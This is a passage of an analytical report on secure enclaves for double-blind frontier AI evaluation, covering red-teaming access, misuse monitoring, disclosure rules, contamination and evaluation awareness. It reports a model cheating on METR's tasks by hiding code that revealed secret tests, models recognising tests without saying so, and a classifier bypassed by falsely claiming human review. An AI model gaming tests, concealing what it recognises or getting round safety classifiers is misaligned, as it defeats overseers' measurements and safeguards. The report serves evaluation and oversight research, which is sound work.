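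The rule could name the people who may read the text and the computers that may decrypt it. The readers should include the whole team, since red-teamers rely on showing each other what they have found. For a helpful-only model, the parties might allow its replies to be shown only in a secured room. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already provide for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). Testers could still remember dangerous answers they had read, whatever the restrictions on computers.

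### Misuse that the owner can't see

NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. The model's owner can check the logs for misuse when testers use such a model through the owner's ordinary interface, but sees only encrypted traffic when they use it in an enclave.

A dishonest evaluator could then use a helpful-only model to prepare a real cyberattack, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise for outside access in general. An outsider could also steal an honest tester's login. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists compromised credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among seven categories of security risk. An enclave makes both harder to notice. Hurel and colleagues recommend time-bound access, and accounts that expire every evening would limit the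 damage.

The parties could also put a monitor in the enclave that both have read and approved. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built something similar for people who use an AI agent and can't tell whether its developer really runs the advertised safety filter. The filter's public code runs in an enclave together with the developer's private agent. For each response, the enclave signs a report that contains a hash of the filter's code and the value

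d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's message and r is the response. In an evaluation, the owner would be the one who wants this proof, to know that the filter had checked the testers' conversation.

In simulated attacks, the verification caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the signed report or the response. Responses and filter checks took 34% longer on average than without an enclave, and signing added about a tenth of a second, which is acceptable in a chat. However, the language models behind the agent and the filter ran on outside services. A double-blind evaluation would have to run the monitor's model inside the enclave as well, to keep the prompts from leaving it.

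The proof shows that the filter ran, which doesn't mean that the filter works well. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged about 11% of safe content. Suppose that testers have 1,000 exchanges with a model, five of which are misuse. At those rates, the monitor would produce:

Correct flags: 5 × 0.54 ≈ 3

False flags: 995 × 0.11 ≈ 109

Someone would have to read 112 flagged exchanges to find three cases of misuse, and if the owner read them, it would see much of the test. A dishonest tester could also practise on a copy of the filter, as with an open-weight auditor.

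Red-teaming would probably trigger far more false flags, because testers ask for dangerous content on purpose. A monitor that looks for harmful text can't distinguish honest testers from criminals. It should instead look for signs that someone has left the agreed scope, such as a real network address, a subject outside the test plan or activity in the middle of the night. A supervisor at the evaluator's organisation could review these flags, while the owner received only a daily count. The enclave could also keep an encrypted log that the two parties could only open together, for use if a serious suspicion arose later.

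Even so, a tester who misuses a single answer may leave nothing suspicious in the log, so the owner would still have to rely on vetting and contracts, much as it does without an enclave.

### What open collaboration provided

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI, whose testers had deep access and told the companies what they found. Much of the work concerned safeguards, especially classifiers, which are separate programs that detect harmful requests and answers.

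From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. The teams met about once a week, and the work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

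Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process, in which testers received versions of the company's models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They found, for instance, that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content could bypass a classifier entirely. Anthropic says that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries and that repeated testing exposed more complex weaknesses.

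Much of this access would also be possible in an enclave:

| What the companies provided | Would an enclave permit it? |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only and partly protected models | Yes, but the owner couldn't watch how testers used them |
| Live classifier scores | Yes, if the classifiers ran beside the model |
| The written reasoning of safety monitors | Yes, as more text that leaves the enclave |
| Switching off individual safeguards | Yes, through settings agreed in advance |
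| Repairs followed by new tests | Only if the evaluator disclosed its findings |
| Internal policies and safeguard designs | The owner would have to show them to people |
| Tests of the complete product | Only if the enclave contained the complete product |

The last row matters because OpenAI found end-to-end testing especially useful. UK AISI discovered settings in the product that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. An enclave that held only the model and its classifiers would not include those settings or the account-level monitoring that bans suspicious users. By the end of the collaboration, UK AISI was setting off many moderation flags while developing its successful attacks, so a real attacker would probably have been noticed. An enclave could at least run the same monitors and report how many flags each attack caused.

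The companies had an interest in presenting the collaborations as a success, and nobody compared the results with those of a team with less access. But UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

### Telling the owner what to repair

The repairs depended on the companies seeing the attacks. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in CAISI's report within one business day of receiving it. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure its monitors as it improved them, which it could not have done with only a success rate. After another universal jailbreak, Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture to deal with the underlying weakness.

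Keeping test material secret from the model's owner therefore makes less sense in a test of safeguards than in a test of dangerous abilities. If the owner learns that its model can plan a cyberattack, it can restrict access without seeing the secret tasks. But if someone gets past its classifier, the owner needs to know how they did it to know what to fix.

The evaluator still has a reason to hold something back, because the owner could train the classifier to block the reported prompts and nothing else. Before the session, the parties could agree on rules such as these:

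| Finding | What the owner receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that endangers people who already use the product | Every step needed to reproduce it | At once |
| Universal jailbreak of an unreleased system | Some working examples | As soon as the evaluator has confirmed it |
| Dangerous ability | The score and a general description | At the end of the evaluation |
| Secret tasks and remaining attack examples | The full set | When the evaluator no longer needs them |

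Suppose the evaluator has found 20 wordings of the same jailbreak and discloses ten. If the repaired system blocks those ten but eight of the other ten still work, the owner hasn't fixed the underlying weakness. Each repair changes the software's hash, so the parties would have to approve the new version or agree beforehand that the classifier may change. The rules should also give the owner time to repair the system before the evaluator publishes anything.

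Late disclosure can lead to disputes about whether the model gave the reported answer. The enclave could help settle them by signing a hash of each exchange as it happens, as in Jin, Duan and colleagues' system. When the evaluator reveals the exchange months later, the owner can check it against the hash. The hash should also cover a secret random number, because otherwise the owner could guess at short exchanges and check the guesses against the hash.

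An evaluator might also help fix a problem it finds without handing over its prompts. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and now runs on Claude's traffic. In an enclave, the parties could train such a classifier on the evaluator's secret findings and release only the classifier. The owner could still learn something about those findings by testing what the classifier blocks.

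### Safeguard details that people have to read

Testers search for weaknesses more efficiently when they know how the defences work. Anthropic therefore gave its testers the architecture of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. Owners have good reason to hesitate before sharing such details, because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, leaks could help attackers get around the safeguards and could also benefit competitors.

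An enclave can do little to stop people from remembering a design document they have read, but it can protect details that only a program needs. For example, an automated attack could use exact classifier scores inside the enclave while human testers saw only "low", "medium" or "high". Coarse scores would also make it harder to train a copy of the classifier, but testers would find it harder to see whether a small change had helped.

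When evaluators do need details such as filters and thresholds, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting them view these for a limited time in a controlled environment that records what they do. If the owner keeps that record, it will learn which safeguards interest the testers. A third party could keep the record instead, or the testers could receive one standard set of documents, which would reveal nothing about their plans.

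A successful attack that relies on inside knowledge is also weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same. OpenAI notes that UK AISI found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to find without the same access. An evaluator could therefore have one team attack without the documents, then have a second team read them and attack, and report the two results separately.

### Trials that measure help to novices

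Red-teaming shows what skilled people can get a model to do. A human-uplift trial measures how much the model helps people with a task they would otherwise struggle to do. It requires a comparison group and, in biology, often a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

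The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, but the difference was not statistically significant. More participants succeeded at growing cells in the AI group (68.8%) than in the internet group (55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

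These results don't show that the models were harmless, because only nine people completed the core tasks. A larger trial could give a clearer answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 318 people

That is more than four times as many participants in total as Hong and colleagues had. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what current models would add.

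An enclave could host the chats in such a trial with only modest computing power. At an average of 23 prompts a day, the 77 people in the AI group sent roughly 65,000 prompts over the eight weeks. Attestation could also record which model version each person used, which would help because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial.

Everything else would take place outside the enclave. The participants have to know the tasks and read the replies, so the release rule would have to cover dozens of people recruited from the public. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and an owner may be reluctant to give an unreleased model of this kind to so many strangers. The researchers also needed the chat logs to learn that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Staff had to test living cells and physical samples in the laboratory to determine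 whether participants had succeeded.

Such a trial also takes too long for most pre-release evaluations. Its 39 sessions alone took nearly twice the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, without counting recruitment, safety training or analysis. An evaluator with an enclave and three weeks could run a thorough red-team exercise, but it would have to rely on earlier trials to judge how much the model's answers would help a novice in a laboratory.

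## How does secrecy make a result less reliable?

Secrecy can stop people from noticing that a model cheated, that a question was faulty or that the tested system differed from the product. But it makes a test result more reliable in one respect, because a model owner that never sees the questions can't train on them.

### What a secret test prevents

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how training a model on a test affects its score on that test. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored barely higher than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply.

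The models had only memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, the same as for uncontaminated models.

A hundred copies is a large dose. For the largest model:

Training text: 344 million parameters × 20 tokens ≈ 6.9 billion tokens

100 copies of the test: 100 × 1.4 million = 140 million tokens, about 2% of the text

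A leaked test would make up a far smaller share of a frontier model's training text than in these experiments. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test. A company could also train a finished model directly on leaked questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not try.

Evaluators often expose their test questions by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for running private tests in enclaves, cites a survey of papers that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of those papers, the researchers may have sent test data through an interface whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on it. The survey counted 4.7 million exposed samples from 263 benchmarks, though that doesn't prove OpenAI trained on them.

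Contamination may also be less common than these numbers suggest. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit of five models on two public benchmarks. The researchers compared scores on the public questions with scores on freshly written versions, and used questions that had never been public as a control. No model met their preset criterion for contamination, but they could have missed a small effect because they drew only 200 questions from each benchmark.

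Some test owners keep only part of a test secret. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics questions from Epoch, a research institute, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. Epoch can compare a model's scores on the two groups, but 50 questions is not many. If the model gets about half of each group right, the standard error of the difference is

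√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

Contamination would have to raise the score by about 15 points before this comparison clearly revealed it. An enclave avoids the problem by hiding the whole test from the company.

### When nobody reads the transcripts

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time (its 50% time horizon). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

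METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
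|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged the model partly by other benchmark scores from OpenAI and by the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Suppose METR had run the same tasks in an enclave that released only one number. If the grader had checked only whether the final answers passed, METR would have received a figure above 270 hours, with no sign that the model had cheated. If the grader had caught the cheating and counted it as failure, the figure would have been 11.3 hours, which looks like an ordinary result. In both cases, METR would have missed the main finding, that its tasks could no longer measure this model reliably.

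It is also hard to say how to score an attempt in which the model cheats. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without cheating, but counting it as a success can credit the model with a skill it lacks. In a hacking test, finding a flaw in the grader may itself be evidence of the skill being tested.

The enclave could therefore report the score under all three rules. Three estimates, each with the two ends of its interval, make nine numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 144 bits, too few to contain a 256-bit decryption key. But the scoring program first has to recognise the cheating, and its developers will not think of every trick.

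People therefore need to read some of the transcripts, and a random sample may not be enough. In CAISI's old test records, the share of runs with successful cheating ranged from 0.1% to 4.8%. An evaluator who read 20 random transcripts would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case at the highest rate, but only 2% at the lowest. Releasing the successful attempts at the longest tasks would be better. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the time horizon.

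METR, which had access to the model's raw reasoning, suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who can't read the transcripts would have trouble finding out whether clearer instructions would reduce cheating.

Graders can bias a score even when the model behaves well. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, from ICLR Blogposts, warns about evaluation companies that also sell training data to the developers they grade. In a simulation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet represented two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. Both graders then compared the two trained models on 805 questions. GPT-4o chose the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose it 39% of the time.

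The simulation used AI models in place of human graders, whose bias may be larger or smaller. Still, if outsiders can't see the grading, the evaluator should disclose whether its graders also produce training data for the model owner. A second grader could score the same answers inside the enclave, and the enclave could release both scores.

### Faulty questions in a secret test

Many tests contain serious mistakes, and finding them takes a lot of reading. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company describes its audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models change real software. A program first reviewed the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests that graded them, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these checked in two ways:

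- AI agents investigated each flagged task with access to its code and environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total.
- Five experienced software engineers independently reviewed each flagged task, starting from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. These faults make correct solutions fail, so in a test of dangerous capabilities they would contribute to under-elicitation. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed.

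The faults did not simply lower everyone's score. The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, which allows a rough check:

Tasks passed: 0.803 × 731 ≈ 587

Tasks that the agent-assisted review did not judge broken: 731 − 200 = 531

At least 56 passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these tasks were probably too easy to pass, and in others the models may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. So an auditor should read successful attempts as well as failed ones.

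Epoch's FrontierMath shows that an organisation can audit a test that it keeps mostly private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. With 338 problems left, that comes to

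(135 + 12) / (338 + 12) = 42%

Only 12 of the remaining problems are public. Outsiders who saw the earlier scores could not have checked the private problems, so they depended on Epoch to find and announce the errors.

In an enclave evaluation, the evaluator can check its questions, grading code and reference answers without asking the model owner, because all of them are its own. An independent auditor would be more convincing, since people easily overlook their own mistakes. Rajore and colleagues already argued in 2024 that an auditor should be able to check the quality of a private benchmark. A national institute or another evaluator could do this under a confidentiality agreement. It wouldn't have to read the whole test. If 30% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of 100 estimates that share with a standard error of

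√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

This is easily enough to distinguish a test with 30% faulty questions from one with 5%.

The auditor would also want to see models' attempts at the tasks, because an overly strict test is easiest to spot when it rejects a good answer. If the model's attempts can't leave the enclave, the evaluator could collect attempts from open-weight models on its own computers. These would expose many of the same faults, but probably fewer of the ones that only a very capable model encounters.

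The enclave can check the grader without anyone outside reading the test material, by running the reference answers through it and releasing the score, which should be 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used public scoring program gave MATH's own reference solutions about 70%, and then worked with its developers to fix the error.

Patterns in the results can also help identify bad questions. For example, if weak models pass a question that strong models fail, someone should read the question to check for errors. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reviews several statistical methods for choosing which questions to check, but they don't confirm that a question is faulty. They also need results from many models, so they don't work for an unused test like AILuminate's reserve set.

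### The tested system and the product

Attestation can show that an enclave loaded the same weights as a commercial product, but the two systems may still behave differently. They can have different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), token limits, tools, safety filters or serving code. In the Gemini pilot, some of the serving code was never inspected.

These settings can change a score considerably. Epoch AI makes models submit an answer to each FrontierMath problem once they have used 660,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues got better average scores on some of these problems with a higher limit. A model owner who wanted a reassuring result could set a low token limit without changing the weights.

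*AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends recording the test scenarios, random seeds, software versions and a trace of what happened, so that readers can interpret the results. An enclave could put the test settings in one file and include the file's hash in the signed result. The owner could then publish the product's settings, or show them to the evaluator, and explain any differences from the tested ones. To prove that the product uses the settings the owner disclosed, the owner would have to run it in an enclave too, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues.

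Sending the same public questions to both systems, the control that was missing from the Gemini pilot, would be cheaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7.5 percentage points, as large as the one Schnabl and colleagues found, when scores are near 50%, an evaluator would need about

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.075² ≈ 698 questions for each system

Comparing the answers question by question would probably reduce this number. The evaluator should also repeat the check after a major update, because a signed result applies only to the version that was in the enclave.

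### Which models and results become public

The hardware may determine which models evaluators test. If they test only models that fit on a single GPU, as in Google's pilot, the published results will cover a company's cheaper products but not its largest models, which may have the most dangerous abilities. An evaluator can at least state which of the company's models it did not test and why.

The owner may also publish only its best results. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that keeping test questions private doesn't remove the incentive to do this.

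To see how much luck can add, suppose that 27 equally good versions take a test of 400 questions and get about half of them right. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points

The highest of 27 such scores is on average about two standard deviations, or five points, too high. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a company would have a reason to choose the lowest score, which would be too low by the same amount.

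An enclave can make this kind of selection easier to detect. Both parties have to approve every run, so the evaluator knows how many versions the owner submitted. They could also agree to log each run publicly before anyone knows the result, and to publish the total number of runs next to the score.

### Would a model notice that it is in an enclave?

Recent models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records from tests from 333 records from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model did best.

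A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as with Claude Mythos Preview. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Unprompted, however, Opus 4.6 raised the possibility in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who looked only for spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

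Donnelly and colleagues then trained an open model to add a special sign to its answers whenever it recognised a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, 5% of the requests in HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour, and 15% of real conversations. The researchers could not reliably predict the sign from the model's activations using probes or two other kinds of tool. Reading activations inside an enclave may therefore not settle whether a model has recognised a test.

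It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The experiments with Anthropic's models and o3 found an effect, but Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed open models' answers little or not at all.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how an enclave or a closed network affects the reliability of a result. The nearest evidence is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues separated clues in the task from clues in the environment. They took records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had another model re-enact the same tasks in a simulated environment. When models had to pick which of two records came from the test, most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. In the same environment,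 tasks that gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research still looked like tests.

Souly and colleagues note that risky tasks may look suspicious to a model in any environment, because models rarely receive them in real use. Moving such a task into an enclave would probably make little difference.

A model shouldn't be able to detect the enclave during a conversation or a fixed set of prompts, because it receives the same text as on an ordinary server. An agent that runs commands inside an enclave could notice more. Operating system messages may mention encrypted memory, and missing internet access or unusually little software may also look suspicious.

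Isolation can also remove clues that an agent is being tested. In early experiments for *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents ran without a sandbox, and some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what the researchers might be testing. Putting each agent in a sandbox with its own view of the files solved this problem, but the evidence is anecdotal and the researchers did not measure the effect.

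An evaluator could adapt the method of Souly and colleagues to measure how an enclave affects a model's ability to recognise a test. The evaluator would run the same ordinary coding tasks on a normal machine and in an enclave, each with and without internet access, and then ask the model which records came from a test. These tasks need not be secret, so other researchers could check the results. For the secret test itself, software in the enclave could ask the model the same question about its transcripts from that test, and release only how well the model told them apart from public records of real use. Li and colleagues found that the best wording for the question differs between models, so the evaluator should first choose the wording using public examples. A model could also deliberately misreport what it had recognised.

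### When the parties erase the evidence

After a double-blind run, the parties shut down the enclave and lose anything they have not saved. If someone later suspects that the grader was faulty, nobody can regrade the original answers with a corrected version. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes the same problem for tests in its field whose data are not public. Independent researchers can't verify the scores or tell what kinds of cases the test contained.

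The parties could repeat the run in a new enclave if they kept the exact model version, test and settings, and if the owner agreed again. They could also encrypt a copy of the transcripts with a key split between the parties, as they could for training checkpoints. A second grader could then score the original answers without rerunning the model.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes publishing hashes of the questions and answers before a test, so that nobody can quietly replace them. It also proposes retiring a fixed share of the questions each round and making the test public after the evaluation. *LLM Olympiad* argues for a sealed exam, with all tasks and grading code released after scoring.

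These proposals work well for mathematics or programming. Publishing questions about biological weapons could be dangerous, so an independent auditor would have to read the retired questions in private. Another evaluator could also write its own secret test of the same ability. If each test has 1,000 questions and the model gets about half right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

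√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

A three-point difference would then be unremarkable, but a ten-point difference would suggest that the tests measure different things or that something went wrong.

Readers have to take some results on trust even without an enclave. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An enclave could sign the score to prove where it came from, but a contract could still stop the evaluator from publishing it.

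### What the parties can negotiate

Only some of these threats come from the enclave itself. Others come from the release rule or would affect an ordinary evaluation as well.

| Threat | Main cause | Can the parties negotiate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees how the model got its score | Release rule | Yes, by letting named people read selected transcripts |
| Nobody can check the run later | Agreement to erase the records | Yes, by keeping a sealed copy |
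| Faulty questions go unnoticed | Secrecy of the test | Yes, by admitting an auditor |
| The product uses other settings | Any test outside the product | Partly, by disclosing and comparing the settings |
| Large models go untested | Enclave hardware | No, they need larger enclaves |
| An agent notices the closed environment | Enclave or sandbox design | Partly, by allowing more software or network access |
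| The task itself looks like a test | Design of the test | No, the evaluator has to write more realistic tasks |

When a threat comes from the release rule, the parties can often compromise between releasing only a score and releasing every transcript. For example, two named evaluators could read selected transcripts in a secured room, as in red-teaming. That would probably be enough to discover the cheating in a test like METR's.

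## How do enclaves compare with other ways to give evaluators deep access?

Of the five arrangements compared here, only an enclave is designed to hide both the weights from the evaluator and the test from the model owner. But the others already permit more kinds of test. Companies have given evaluators helpful-only models, reasoning traces and fine-tuning access without an enclave, while the published enclave tests of a company's secret model have used only fixed prompts.

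| Arrangement | Elicitation it permits | Secrets it protects | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface with a no-logging contract | Adaptive prompting, agents with outside tools, large token budgets | The weights and most of the architecture | The owner, not to keep or read the tests |
| Special interface | The same, plus helpful-only models, reasoning traces or fine-tuning | The weights, but less of the architecture if log-probabilities leave | The owner, with tests and training data; the evaluator, with a more dangerous model |
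| Evaluators inside the company | Whatever the company's own staff can do, if the company agrees | The weights from outsiders, but little between the two parties | The evaluator's staff, and the owner who runs the machines |
| Weights in a government or third-party facility | Whatever the facility's hardware can run | The tests | The facility's operator and everyone who can reach the weights |
| Enclave | Potentially most of the above | The weights and the tests, within the limits of the release rule | The chip maker, and whoever has physical control of the machine |

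A no-logging contract is the cheapest option, but the evaluator can't easily check that the owner keeps to it. Some companies offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether evaluators get this option and whether anyone could verify it. When the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and, as a precaution, kept their fully private set away from the company's interface.

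A special interface allows better elicitation but exposes the evaluator's data to the model's owner. If the evaluator fine-tunes a model on examples of dangerous biology, the owner receives those examples in plain text and learns what the evaluator considers dangerous.

Evaluators who work inside a company can use its tools, question its engineers and find out which other versions of the model exist. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have published an account of these evaluators' work, so it is unclear whether they will be able to fine-tune a model or only observe the company's own tests.

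Working on site also poses a risk to the owner. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries deal with similar problems through staff screening, escorts and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. These measures protect the owner but not the evaluator's test, which still runs on the owner's machines.

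Embedded evaluators and an enclave could work well together. The evaluators could confirm that the company had submitted its most capable version, which attestation can't show, and the enclave could keep the test secret.

If the owner sends its weights to a government or third-party facility, the evaluator can keep its tests in-house and try any method the hardware supports. But the owner can't take back a copy that leaks. Hurel and colleagues recount that in February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the files, and someone published the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A secure facility would have much stricter controls, but the owner would still depend on another organization's staff to protect the weights.

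Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone to trust with everything.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels, each of which includes the one before it.

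| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, helpful-only versions, checkpoints, reasoning traces, safety filters that can be switched off | System prompt, list of safeguards, topics covered in training | "Best practice" |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Adds sampling settings and the company's evaluation methods | "The state of the art" |
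| AL3 (white-box) | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to the safety filters | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | "More innovative" |

Fine-tuning on custom data therefore counts as grey-box access, while choosing the loss function counts as white-box access.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significantly more capable models. They would consider AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation or when privacy tools can support it. A company can also mix levels, for example by granting grey-box access with little documentation. But one kind of access can't always replace another. Even with the full training dataset, an evaluator limited to prompts would struggle to find a hidden backdoor.

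The definitions of the access levels are not settled. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but place raw reasoning traces at AL2 rather than AL1. Charnock and colleagues also list observing activations as a grey-box method, yet leave it out of their table for AL2. An evaluation agreement should therefore name the permitted methods as well as the level.

Enclave designs fall at all three levels:

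| Enclave design | Level of model access | Tried on a company's secret model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, complete answers returned | Part of AL1 | Yes, in the Gemini pilot |
| Live red-teaming of a helpful-only model | AL1 | No |
| Fixed training recipe with the evaluator's examples | AL2 | No |
| Recording and steering activations | Between AL2 and AL3 | No, only on the openly available GLM-5.1 |
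| Custom losses or the evaluator's own training code | AL3 | No |

The scale fits enclaves imperfectly because it combines what evaluators can do with what they can see. Through an ordinary interface, an evaluator can use activations only by receiving them. In an enclave, the evaluator's program could read every activation and gradient and release only six summary numbers. The program would have AL3 access, while the people who ran it would see less than an ordinary customer does. The parties should therefore agree separately on what the program may use and what the release rule lets out.

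An enclave also does little to protect the information that comes with each level of access, such as training details and internal test reports, because people have to read it to design a good test.

### Whose secrets get protected?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice and most proposals neglect the evaluator's secrets. An early proposal from Trask and others would let evaluators run many kinds of audit on a private model, but only after the owner had read all the audit code. Two proposals protect the model with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but assume the owner sees the whole audit.

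They attribute part of this imbalance to evaluators' weak bargaining power. Evaluations are mostly voluntary, so a model owner who dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse. A badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put the model's security at risk.

Hurel and colleagues start from the model owner's perspective. Their paper came from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, government and elsewhere. The paper rejects blanket restrictions and argues that secure access should be "the infrastructure that enables" outside evaluation. Google supported the project, so readers have some reason to check whether the conclusions favour developers.

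The taskforce's risk matrix supports Bucknall and colleagues' complaint. It rates the risks of giving an evaluator various kinds of access, from prompts to training data, but has no entry for the risk that the model's owner reads the evaluator's tests. The taskforce recommends enclaves to guard against model theft and accidental exposure, and makes the developer responsible for providing them. An enclave built only for those purposes might protect the weights well but leave the tests visible to the owner.

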